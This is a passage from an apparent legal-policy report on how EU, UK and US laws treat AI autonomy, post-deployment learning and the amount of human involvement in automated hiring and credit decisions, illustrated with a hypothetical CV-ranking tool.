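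This is almost the reverse of the ISO meaning. A system that keeps its assigned goal but finds its own way to reach it is autonomous under the Parliament's definition but not under ISO's. The hiring database is not autonomous, because it only carries out rules that people wrote. The trained ranking tool probably is. However, once its developer has frozen the tool, its code and learned values are fixed, and a computer only ever carries out its instructions. The Parliament's definition therefore makes sense only if "instructions" means rules that a person deliberately wrote, not everything stored in the program.

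The Parliament wanted operators of high-risk systems to be liable even if they had taken care. It described high risk as the potential of an autonomously operating system to cause significant harm that was random and beyond what people could reasonably expect. An operator could not have escaped liability by arguing that the system's autonomous activity had caused the harm. The Parliament's resolution was not binding. The European Commission proposed a more limited directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The definition in the AI Act does not use the Parliament's wording.

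### Responsibility and the problem of prediction

There is a good argument for tying autonomy to what people can foresee, because fault-based liability usually depends on whether someone intended a harm or should have foreseen it. If a database follows a written rule to reject applicants with career breaks, the person who wrote the rule is an obvious candidate for blame. If a trained tool has learned to reject them, the developer can point to the employer's old records, the employer can reply that it bought a finished product, and the recruiter saw only the shortlist. A payroll program that underpays staff doesn't raise this problem, even though it runs unattended, because someone made a mistake that others can find in the code. The UK and Parliament definitions separate these cases better than the AI Act's meaning of autonomy, under which the payroll program is highly autonomous.

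But how predictable a product is depends on who is predicting. The tool's engineers can run it on thousands of invented CVs, while the employer sees only the rankings it requests and a rejected applicant sees only the result. Neither definition specifies whose view counts.

Testing can also change whether a tool counts as unpredictable. Suppose a vendor creates 10,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career break, and finds that the tool consistently ranks the applicant with the break lower. The vendor can now foresee the behaviour, although the tool has not changed and the mothers it rejects are no better off. If a law covered only unpredictable tools, this test could help take the tool outside the law and remove any duty under it to correct the problem, while a vendor that tested nothing would remain covered.

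A lawmaker could respond with an objective standard, such as what a competent developer would foresee after reasonable testing. That would solve the problem of differing observers and remove the advantage of ignorance. Courts already use such standards to decide, after an accident, whether someone was negligent. The standards work less well for deciding whether a law covers a product, because the vendor needs to know that before selling it. The vendor would also have to decide how much testing is reasonable, which is one of the things the law is supposed to settle.

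How a system was built is easier to establish. Law Gazette describes the two UK characteristics as an inevitable consequence of how developers design machine-learning systems. If that is right, a legal definition can depend on whether people wrote the system's rules or a model derived them from data. That fact is settled before the product goes on sale and is the same for every observer. M-25-21 uses roughly this test when it excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules. The test is somewhat over-inclusive, since a simple average calculated from past data may qualify even though its output is easy to predict.

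Lawmakers can also deal with responsibility directly. The AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers according to their roles, so an authority can enforce those duties without establishing who foresaw a particular ranking. Unpredictability is more useful for deciding how closely to monitor a system once the law covers it. M-25-21 requires agencies to design their monitoring of high-impact AI to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in how they use the system. A hiring office would therefore have to keep checking a tool that had performed well in tests, for example after it began receiving applications for a new kind of job.

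## Learning after deployment

A hiring tool's rankings can change because the applicants change or because the tool keeps learning while recruiters use it. The AI Act calls this kind of learning adaptiveness. Several laws mention it alongside autonomy, but a system can have a lot of one and little or none of the other.

### Adaptiveness is not autonomy

Under recital 12 of the AI Act, adaptiveness means "self-learning capabilities" that let a system's behaviour change while it is in use. The European Commission adds that an adapted system may give different results for the same inputs.

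A factory might use a camera and an image classifier to push cracked tiles off a conveyor belt. If the developer freezes the classifier after training, the system can run all night unattended without learning anything. A music app might update its model of a listener's taste after every song, but play nothing until the listener chooses a song. The OECD gives music recommenders as an example of adaptiveness, along with speech recognition that adjusts to one person's voice.

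The recommender still has some autonomy in the AI Act's sense, because it produces its suggestions by itself. But it would have the same autonomy if its developer stopped it from learning.

Learning has a different role in each of the main texts.

| Text | Wording | Role of learning |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Optional |
| OECD Recommendation | AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" | Describes how AI systems differ |
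| US section 238(g), first limb | A system that "can learn from experience" and improves with data | One of two alternative ways to meet the limb |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | "with various levels of autonomy and adaptability" | Paired with autonomy, with no minimum |
| UK white paper of 2023 | "adaptivity" and autonomy | One of two defining characteristics |

Section 238(g) is the only definition that learning alone can bring a system within. The UK's "adaptivity" does not depend on learning during use, so a ranking tool that inferred patterns in training and then stopped learning could be adaptive in the UK sense but not in the AI Act's.

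### If "may" were "must"

A company might train a model on chest X-rays labelled by doctors, freeze it and sell it to hospitals. The European Commission lists diagnostic systems trained on labelled medical images among its examples of AI systems. If Article 3(1) required adaptiveness, this product would fall outside the definition, and the AI Act's duties on data quality, logging and human oversight could not apply to it. A rival product that kept learning from each hospital's scans would be covered. Medical-device law would still apply to both.

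The company could also exploit such a rule by sending hospitals a retrained model every month. Its product would then change as often as many learning systems do, but the company's engineers would make the changes, so the product would have no self-learning capability.

### Why later learning worries regulators

The OECD considers adaptiveness highly significant for regulation because later learning can invalidate assurances about safety and performance that a developer gave at deployment.

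A developer can test a frozen model, M₀, for a property such as treating equally qualified men and women alike. If the model learns, each new batch of data, d, produces another model:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, dₜ)

Here U is the learning procedure and t counts the updates. Testing M₀ for a property does not establish that M₁ or M₅₂ has it. To assure in advance that all later models will have the property, the developer would have to show that every possible sequence of data leads only to models that have it. Even if only ten different batches could arrive each week, there would be 10⁵² possible sequences in a year.

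The OECD suggests building automated tests into the learning process. The ranking tool could test each new version for bias and keep the old one if the new one fails. The developer would not need to foresee every sequence of data, because no version could be used without passing the tests. But a test for bias against women would not detect a new bias against older applicants.

Freezing a model does not remove the problem entirely. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the images may differ from those in the training data, and the frozen model may make more mistakes. However, the developer's earlier results for the old images remain valid. If the system keeps learning, both the images and the model may have changed.

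### Safety functions that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires stricter assessment of systems that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

For example, a metal press may need a device that stops it when a worker's hand comes near. A light barrier with fixed logic is in Part B of the regulation's Annex I. According to the Machinery Expert Group (2026), manufacturers of Part B products can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A camera that does the same job but keeps learning to recognise hands belongs in Part A, and a notified body (an independent organisation) must assess it.

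In the regulation's preamble, the European Union justifies the stricter treatment by the systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, which could make harm more likely and more severe. Manufacturers must also meet specific design rules:

- The risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.
- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
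- The machine must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must arrange to keep for one year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

The limit on movement partly addresses the OECD's concern, because a manufacturer does not have to predict everything a robot arm might learn if a separate control always keeps the arm behind a certain line.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a certification company, asks whether the term covers only systems that learn after deployment or also models that adjust their parameters during training and then stay fixed. The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours the narrower reading. But the preamble's reasons favour the broader one, since a fixed neural network also depends on data and is opaque.

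The preamble excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network can no longer learn, but probably no one "programmed" it in this sense. The narrower reading seems more natural, though a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on it without advice from a notified body. In April 2026 an editorial group was still drafting the official guide to the regulation.

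The regulation also mixes learning with autonomy. Its preamble describes machinery that can learn new actions and "become more autonomous", and several of its design rules apply to self-evolving machinery "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". But its definition of "autonomous mobile machinery", which bidt quotes, depends on whether the machine can work safely without an operator's permanent interaction. A driverless forklift that follows a fixed map could meet that definition without learning anything.

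### How the 2026 amendments affect machinery

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety and standardisation body KAN, describes the change as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

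The amendments kept the two categories of self-evolving systems, so notified bodies will have to assess these systems from January 2027, possibly eighteen months before the new AI requirements apply.

The meaning of "self-evolving" may also determine which machines must meet those requirements. The requirements will cover only AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, and a safety component is high-risk under that article only if the product requires third-party assessment. An ordinary factory robot, for example, is not in either part of the Machinery Regulation's list. If it has a built-in, frozen vision system that stops it near people, and frozen models are not self-evolving, the robot would not need third-party assessment, so its vision system might not be high-risk. Learning could therefore determine whether the main duties apply to a particular machine, even though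 it is optional in the AI Act's definition of an AI system.

### Planned change and substantial modification

Outside machinery, the AI Act has its own rule for high-risk systems that change after sale. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" makes a new assessment necessary. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if it meets both of these conditions:

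- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it changes the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Article 43(4) applies the same idea to systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The 2026 amendments did not alter either rule.

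Suppose the ranking tool updates itself every week, and its provider has documented which data it learns from, which parts of the model can change and which tests each version must pass. An update within those limits is a planned change, even if nobody knew which applicants would move up the ranking. But if the tool learns from recruiters' clicks to rank applicants lower for career breaks, and the provider did not plan for this, the change could easily be a substantial modification.

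A provider should not be able to make every change "planned" by writing only that the model will learn from new data, because Article 43(4) covers changes in performance as well as changes to the system. The provider would do better to set measurable limits, such as a minimum accuracy and a maximum gap between the rejection rates of equally qualified men and women.

The European Union defines "substantial modification" more narrowly for machinery. An unplanned change counts only if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and also requires certain protective measures, such as new guards that involve altering the safety control system. If a robot became slightly more dangerous through learning but needed no such measures, the change would not be a substantial modification.

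### Agents whose behaviour drifts

Nannini and colleagues apply the AI Act's rule on substantial modification to AI agents, which plan and take actions through tools with few human approvals. In their view, an agent that chooses among documented tools has not been substantially modified if the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour. Unplanned changes to the model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training, might count as a substantial modification. The hardest case is behavioural drift, in which an agent finds new uses for its tools or accumulates memories that gradually change how it works.

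One paper concludes that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents on the EU market if the agents' behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. Providers must show that an agent stays within the range of behaviour they assessed, which is impossible if they cannot detect when it goes outside that range. Such an agent would fail the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale.

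The word "currently" is wrong because the high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The transitional rule for systems already on the market could also keep some drifting agents exempt for years, because it is doubtful that drift counts as a significant change in design when nobody redesigns the agent.

For agents that the requirements cover, the argument is mostly sound, but it depends heavily on the word "untraceable". The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs that make their operation traceable, so a system whose changes nobody can trace fails this requirement almost by definition. But an agent can be unpredictable and still traceable.

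Nannini and colleagues recommend saving dated copies of an agent's tools, memory and operating rules. Suppose a hiring agent rejects 50% of 400 applicants in March and 58% of another 400 in June. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, but the agent may have changed or the June applicants may have been weaker. To check, the provider could run the saved March version on the June applications. If it also rejects about 58%, the applicants probably explain the difference, but if it rejects about 50%, the agent has probably changed.

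This method fails if the agent relies on another company's model and that company has withdrawn the March version. The provider also has to compare each version with the one it originally assessed, because many small weekly changes can add up to a large one. In a group of agents, a change in one alters the inputs of the others, which makes the cause harder to find. Nannini and colleagues report that validated methods for evaluating such groups barely exist, so their conclusion is more convincing for groups than for a single agent with complete logs.

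They also point out that the European Commission's general guidance on product law was written for separate software updates, while drift is continuous. Saved versions make the guidance easier to apply, but the provider must still decide how much drift is too much.

### Learning without changing the model

Many agents adapt without changing their model weights. Through in-context learning, a model uses examples or corrections from the current conversation. An agent with persistent memory saves notes and uses them in later conversations. Nannini and colleagues count both as adaptiveness under the AI Act.

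The OECD's explanation supports this view less, because it associates adaptiveness with systems that "continue to evolve their models". Recital 12 of the AI Act is broader because it refers to the behaviour of the system, and the system includes memory as well as the model.

An agent with persistent memory can meet the recital's description of adaptiveness. Suppose a hiring agent notices that a recruiter often rejects people with career breaks, saves this as a preference and ranks the next such applicant lower. The same CV now gets a different result because of something the agent learned in use. To count as adaptive, the agent has to derive something from its experience and apply it to new cases. Storing information should not be enough, because an address book would then qualify too.

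In-context learning is a weaker case of learning after deployment. The earlier messages are part of the model's input, so an answer that changes during a conversation does not show that the system gives different results for the same input. The effect also disappears when the conversation ends, unless the agent saves it. The system's behaviour still arguably changes during use, and recital 12 does not require the change to last.

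Whether a system counts as learning after deployment doesn't affect whether the AI Act covers it, because adaptiveness is optional in the Act's definition. It matters more for machinery, where the trigger for third-party assessment is self-evolving "behaviour", not changing weights. A robot whose safety system saves lessons from near misses and acts on them could need assessment even if its manufacturer froze the underlying model.

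## How much a human must do in automated-decision laws

When an employer uses a ranking tool, an applicant's rights under data-protection law depend on how much a person does before the employer rejects the application, not on whether the tool keeps learning. Laws on automated decision-making rarely contain the word "autonomy", but their thresholds, like autonomy in the AI Act, concern the absence of human involvement. The AI Act applies that test to the design of a system, while these laws apply it to the way an organisation makes a decision. A recruiter's approval can therefore take a ranking tool outside several of these laws.

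The EU has the narrowest threshold and Colorado the broadest. The UK, California and New York City fall in between.

### "Solely" automated decisions in the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025), these include meaningful information about the logic of the decision and a chance to challenge it.

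The law firm says "solely" means without any human intervention. Taken literally, that would let an employer avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter click "approve". Europe's data-protection authorities rejected this idea in guidelines they revised in 2018. In their view, a token gesture is not enough, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

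If a recruiter decides to read only the top twenty of 400 applications ranked by a tool, the ranking determines which applicants a person considers. No person has considered the other 380, so there is a strong argument that the employer rejected them solely by automated means.

### The SCHUFA judgment

A company that calculates scores might try to avoid Article 22 by leaving the final step to someone else. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in Case C-634/21 in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the rest as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

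The Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The Court was concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

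In hiring, the judgment would apply most clearly to a company that scores job-seekers for its own purposes and sells the scores to employers. The vendor of a ranking tool more often processes applications on the employer's instructions, which leaves the employer responsible for the decision. The judgment still weakens the position of an employer whose recruiters almost always follow the ranking. How much is unclear, because the Court did not specify how often a lender must follow a score to draw on it "strongly".

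EU lawmakers did not change Article 22 when they passed the Digital Omnibus on AI in July 2026. The European Commission had proposed changing the article in a separate bill on data law in November 2025. That bill would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also clarify that a solely automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. These changes would make automated rejections easier to justify, but the bill keeps the word "solely", so Article 22 would still cover the same ones. The original wording continues to apply unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt the bill.

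### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 in its own version. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new wording, which took full effect on 5 February 2026, puts into statute roughly what the European authorities had said in guidelines.

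Anyone applying the UK test must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling. A recruiter who reads the CVs therefore has a stronger claim to human involvement than one who sees only scores, even if both can overrule the tool.

The UK also changed the rules that apply once a decision counts as solely automated. An employer may now make such decisions in most cases, provided it informs applicants and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

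Human review therefore has two functions in UK law, as LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, points out. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations may also have to provide it. A recruiter's review before a rejection can keep the decision outside the special rules, while a review after an automated rejection is one of the safeguards under those rules.

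The government can change the threshold without a new act. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* allows a minister, with Parliament's approval, to specify by regulation cases that do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys, advises organisations to watch for these regulations.

The act's test for the intelligence services is much narrower. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision would avoid that label if an officer could reject the computer's result, even if the officer never looked at it. Under the general UK test, the same officer would probably not count as meaningfully involved.

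### Replacing human decisions in California

California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, covers technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. "Substantially" sounds broad, but CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define the phrase as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's part to count as human involvement, the reviewer must meet three requirements:

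- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

Under California's test, a recruiter who fails any of these requirements does not count as human involvement. A recruiter who reads every CV carefully would still fail if they did not know whether a score of 70 means that an applicant is likely to perform well or merely resembles past recruits. The UK's test is less specific, so a lawyer could argue that careful reading was meaningful enough.

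CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) would have covered many more tools than the final version, because it also included technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, meaning that its output is a key factor in them. The draft would have covered a ranking that a competent recruiter weighs heavily, but the final version does not. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* links the narrowing to concerns raised by Governor Gavin Newsom about stifling the AI industry.

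The CPPA also deleted its references to artificial intelligence. One commenter feared that companies would call their algorithms "AI" and claim to be exempt. The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that replaces human decisions. Even databases and spreadsheets are exempt only if they do not replace human decision-making. A database that automatically rejects every applicant without a degree can therefore fall within California's regulations, although the AI Act does not cover it.

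Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply by 1 January 2027. They must notify people beforehand and explain on request how the technology produced its output. People can generally opt out, but employers need not offer this for a hiring tool they use only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, as long as the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The rules do not apply to government bodies or many non-profit organisations.

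### Weighing the score in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

New York City's rules narrow the meaning of "substantially assist". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law applies only if the employer relies exclusively on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors. A competent recruiter can therefore make every decision personally and still be using a covered tool.

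The rule on weight depends on how an employer groups its criteria. Suppose the tool's score counts for 40% of the final result, an interview for 35% and a work sample for 25%. The score has the largest weight, so the law applies. If the employer combines the interview and the work sample into a "human assessment" worth 60%, the score no longer has the largest weight, although every applicant gets the same result. An authority that looked only at the employer's description of its process could miss that only the grouping had changed.

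*New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by Fisher Phillips, a firm that advises employers, states that the law does not apply to employers as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision.

### Material influence in Colorado

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI act in May 2026, before the act had applied. Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that "materially influences" a decision about employment, lending, housing or another listed area. The technology's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

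A ranking tool can meet this test even if a trained recruiter reads every application and gives the score less weight than the interview. Human review does not exempt the employer, and a rejected applicant can request it afterwards, along with the correction of inaccurate data. The employer must also notify applicants before using the tool and describe the tool's role within 30 days of a rejection.

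Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the new act. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (November 2026) still gave 1 January as the date for both Colorado and California, and described their thresholds as "vastly different".

The line between a minimal factor and a material one is still in dispute. The state's draft rules of October 2026 include a presumption of material influence. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to narrow the presumption to match the statute. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations jointly asked for stronger rules.

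Colorado's separate privacy law recognises a middle category between automated and human decisions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, people can opt out of profiling for decisions such as loans if the processing is "solely automated" or "human reviewed". A company may refuse the request if the processing is "human involved", which requires a person to consider the data meaningfully and have authority to change the outcome. The law does not protect job applicants, so these categories do not apply to people ranked by a hiring tool.

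Connecticut's threshold for employment tools is close to Colorado's. From October 2027, Connecticut employers must disclose a tool if its output is a "substantial factor" in altering an employment decision (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026).

### One hiring tool under five laws

The table shows which of seven ways of handling 400 applications meet each law's threshold, assuming the employer and the applicants are otherwise within that law's scope. The first six use the trained ranking tool, and the last uses only a database with rules that people wrote.

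| What happens | GDPR | UK | California | New York City | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool rejects 200 applicants overnight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A recruiter approves those rejections with one click | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A recruiter reads only the top twenty applications | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| A recruiter who does not understand the score reads all 400; the score counts for 20% | Probably not | Arguable | Yes, read literally | No | Yes |
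| A trained recruiter reads all 400; the score counts for 40%, more than anything else | Arguable after SCHUFA | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes |
| A trained recruiter reads all 400; the score counts for 20%, less than the interview | No | No | No | No | Probably |
| A database rejects everyone without a degree, and nobody checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

The order from narrow to broad is only approximate. Because California sets requirements for the human reviewer, its rules can cover a tool that New York City's law excludes for having too little weight in the decision. Under SCHUFA, the GDPR may also cover some decisions that California's rules do not. If a bank employee understands a credit score, studies the file and has the authority to ignore the score, California's rules do not apply. But the GDPR might treat the score itself as the decision if the employee's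 decisions almost always match it.

The order reverses for the database in the last row. New York City's law covers only tools derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and Colorado's act excludes databases. The European and Californian rules have no such limit, so they protect applicants rejected by either a crude filter or a trained model.

### Employers who decide that the law does not apply

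Employers have to work out for themselves whether their use of a tool crosses one of these thresholds. The best evidence of how this works comes from New York City.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and early 2024, the law's first months. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). These figures don't measure present compliance.

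The 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might have had no automated hiring tool, might have decided that its recruiters had the main say, or might have ignored its obligations. Outsiders cannot tell which, so researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also note that two employers could use identical models but have different legal duties because they give the output different weight.

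Some employers avoided the law because they stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That would also reduce the number of audits without anyone breaking the law.

Employers' discretion may also distort the published results. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a poor result also had a reason to keep its audit private or to decide that the law did not apply.

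*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found more audits than the earlier count, collecting 44 reports that covered 116 audits up to early November 2024. It found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, although an industry report estimated that more than 98% used software to manage job applications. Much of that software may not rank applicants, so the gap between the two percentages does not show how many companies broke the law.

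In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. They also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department.

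The Comptroller's findings are evidence of weak enforcement, but they do not show how many employers wrongly placed themselves outside the law. Cunningham and Witt report a more relevant finding, that the department did not consistently use the city's technical experts when deciding whether a tool was covered. The department has agreed to improve its enforcement, including by interviewing employers and watching demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. That could help it discover how much weight recruiters actually give a score.

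### Whether reviewers change decisions

Except for Colorado's, these thresholds rely on the idea that a person who takes part in a decision can change it. Experience in Poland suggests that people may rarely do so. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change a profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Panoptykon's explanations included lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors. Poland abolished the system in 2019.

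A low rate of changes could mean that clerks deferred to the computer or that its profiles were accurate and gave them little reason to make changes. To find out whether clerks deferred, researchers would need to know what they would have decided without seeing the computer's answer.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues report an experiment in which 528 people chose between applicants for various jobs, with or without advice from a simulated AI. Participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's applicants in up to 90% of cases.

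The participants were not recruiters who would have to work with the people they chose, so the effect may be smaller in real hiring. But many followed the advice even though they could read the CVs and were free to reject it. A competent recruiter with full authority might do the same, and California's rules would still not cover the tool.

### Stricter tests of review

Lawmakers and regulators can deal with superficial review by defining more precisely what a reviewer must do. Under the new Colorado act, a reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must not "default" to the output.

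An authority can identify the worst cases of inadequate human review from a tool's logs, without having to judge what the reviewer was thinking. For example, if a recruiter approved 380 rejections in half an hour, each one took less than five seconds on average, which is too little time to read a CV.

It is harder to prove that a careful reviewer defaulted to the output, because the reviewer may have good reason to agree with the tool. An employer could have recruiters assess 40 of the 400 applications before they see the ranking, then compare those assessments with their final decisions. If the recruiters wanted to interview eight applicants whom the tool ranked near the bottom, but dropped all eight after seeing the ranking, the tool probably influenced them heavily. None of the five laws expressly requires such a comparison.

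The effect of a stricter definition also depends on where lawmakers use it. In California, a review that meets the definition takes the employer outside the rules. A good argument for this is that it rewards employers for having a competent person consider each application, which is much of what applicants want. But these rules then don't require the employer to tell applicants about the tool, so applicants are unlikely to question whether the review was adequate.

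Colorado's approach is better in this respect, because applicants learn about the tool whether or not a recruiter was involved. But the employer must offer a human review only if a rejected applicant asks for it, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that has rejected 380 people could argue that rereading all their applications would cost too much. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on this right by 1 January 2027, and could use them to limit that argument.

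## Level of autonomy as a measure of the oversight required

A recruiter's review does not remove a ranking tool from the AI Act's scope, but the tool's degree of independence still affects what its provider must do. Three provisions of the Act treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Article 6(3) exempts some systems on a different ground, their limited influence on decisions. The Digital Omnibus on AI left Articles 6(3), 7 and 14 unchanged in July 2026.

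| Provision | What counts | Who judges it | Possible result for a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(3) | A high-risk system's level of autonomy, with its risks and context | The provider, before sale | Stronger or weaker oversight measures |
| Article 7(2)(d) | How far a system acts autonomously, and whether a person can override it | The European Commission | A new use joins the high-risk list |
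| Annex XIII(e) | A general-purpose model's level of autonomy and its tools | The European Commission | The model carries the duties for systemic risk |
| Article 6(3) | Whether the task is narrow, preparatory or similar | The provider, before sale | The system leaves the high-risk class |

### Oversight in proportion to autonomy

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of Article 14(3), which requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a tool that ranks job applications could make it hold every rejection email until noon. It could also instruct employers to have a recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications each morning.

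The provider has to choose these measures before it sells the tool, when it may not know how employers will set it up. If the tool has an option to send rejections automatically, the provider should design its safeguards for that option, even if it expects most customers to leave it off.

Under Article 14(4), the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. They do not have to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification (such as picking out a face in a crowd), where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for policing and border control.

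The Act does not explain how to weigh autonomy against risk and context. A tool that rejects 200 applicants overnight is more autonomous than one that only advises a recruiter, but the second can do as much harm if the recruiter follows nearly all its advice. Article 14(4) mentions this danger of over-reliance, particularly for systems that give recommendations. A provider should therefore not treat low autonomy as a reason for weak oversight.

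The *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding document from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, gives little help with weighing a system's level of autonomy under Article 14(3). It interprets the provision as dividing work between provider and deployer, and its explanation does not set out levels of autonomy. It also uses "autonomy" to mean the human overseer's freedom to ignore or stop the system, so a tool that is hard to override leaves people with less autonomy in this sense.

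The guideline's most useful suggestion is a "forced error mode", which makes the system produce errors on purpose to test its overseers. A vendor could place five strong applicants at the bottom of a practice ranking and count how many the recruiters move back up. That would reveal more about the quality of oversight than a label such as "medium autonomy".

A European standard on human oversight could eventually add detail, but according to Nannini and colleagues, it was still a confidential working draft in early 2026.

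### Adding uses to the high-risk list

Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use to the high-risk list without a new act of Parliament and Council. The use must fall within one of the list's eight areas and pose at least as great a risk as the uses already on it. One criterion for assessing that risk covers both "the extent to which the AI system acts autonomously" and whether a person can override a potentially harmful decision or recommendation.

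The list covers AI that prices life and health insurance, for example, but not home insurance. If insurers began using systems that refused home cover automatically, and staff could not reverse a refusal, both facts would strengthen the case for adding this use to the list. Home insurance would first have to count as an essential private service.

The Commission adds whole categories of use to the high-risk list, so it has to judge how systems in each category typically work. An insurer's system could be classified as high-risk because competitors' systems act alone, even if the insurer's own staff make every decision. The system's low autonomy would then affect only how its oversight is designed, unless the system qualified for an exemption under Article 6(3).

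### Designating a model as a systemic risk

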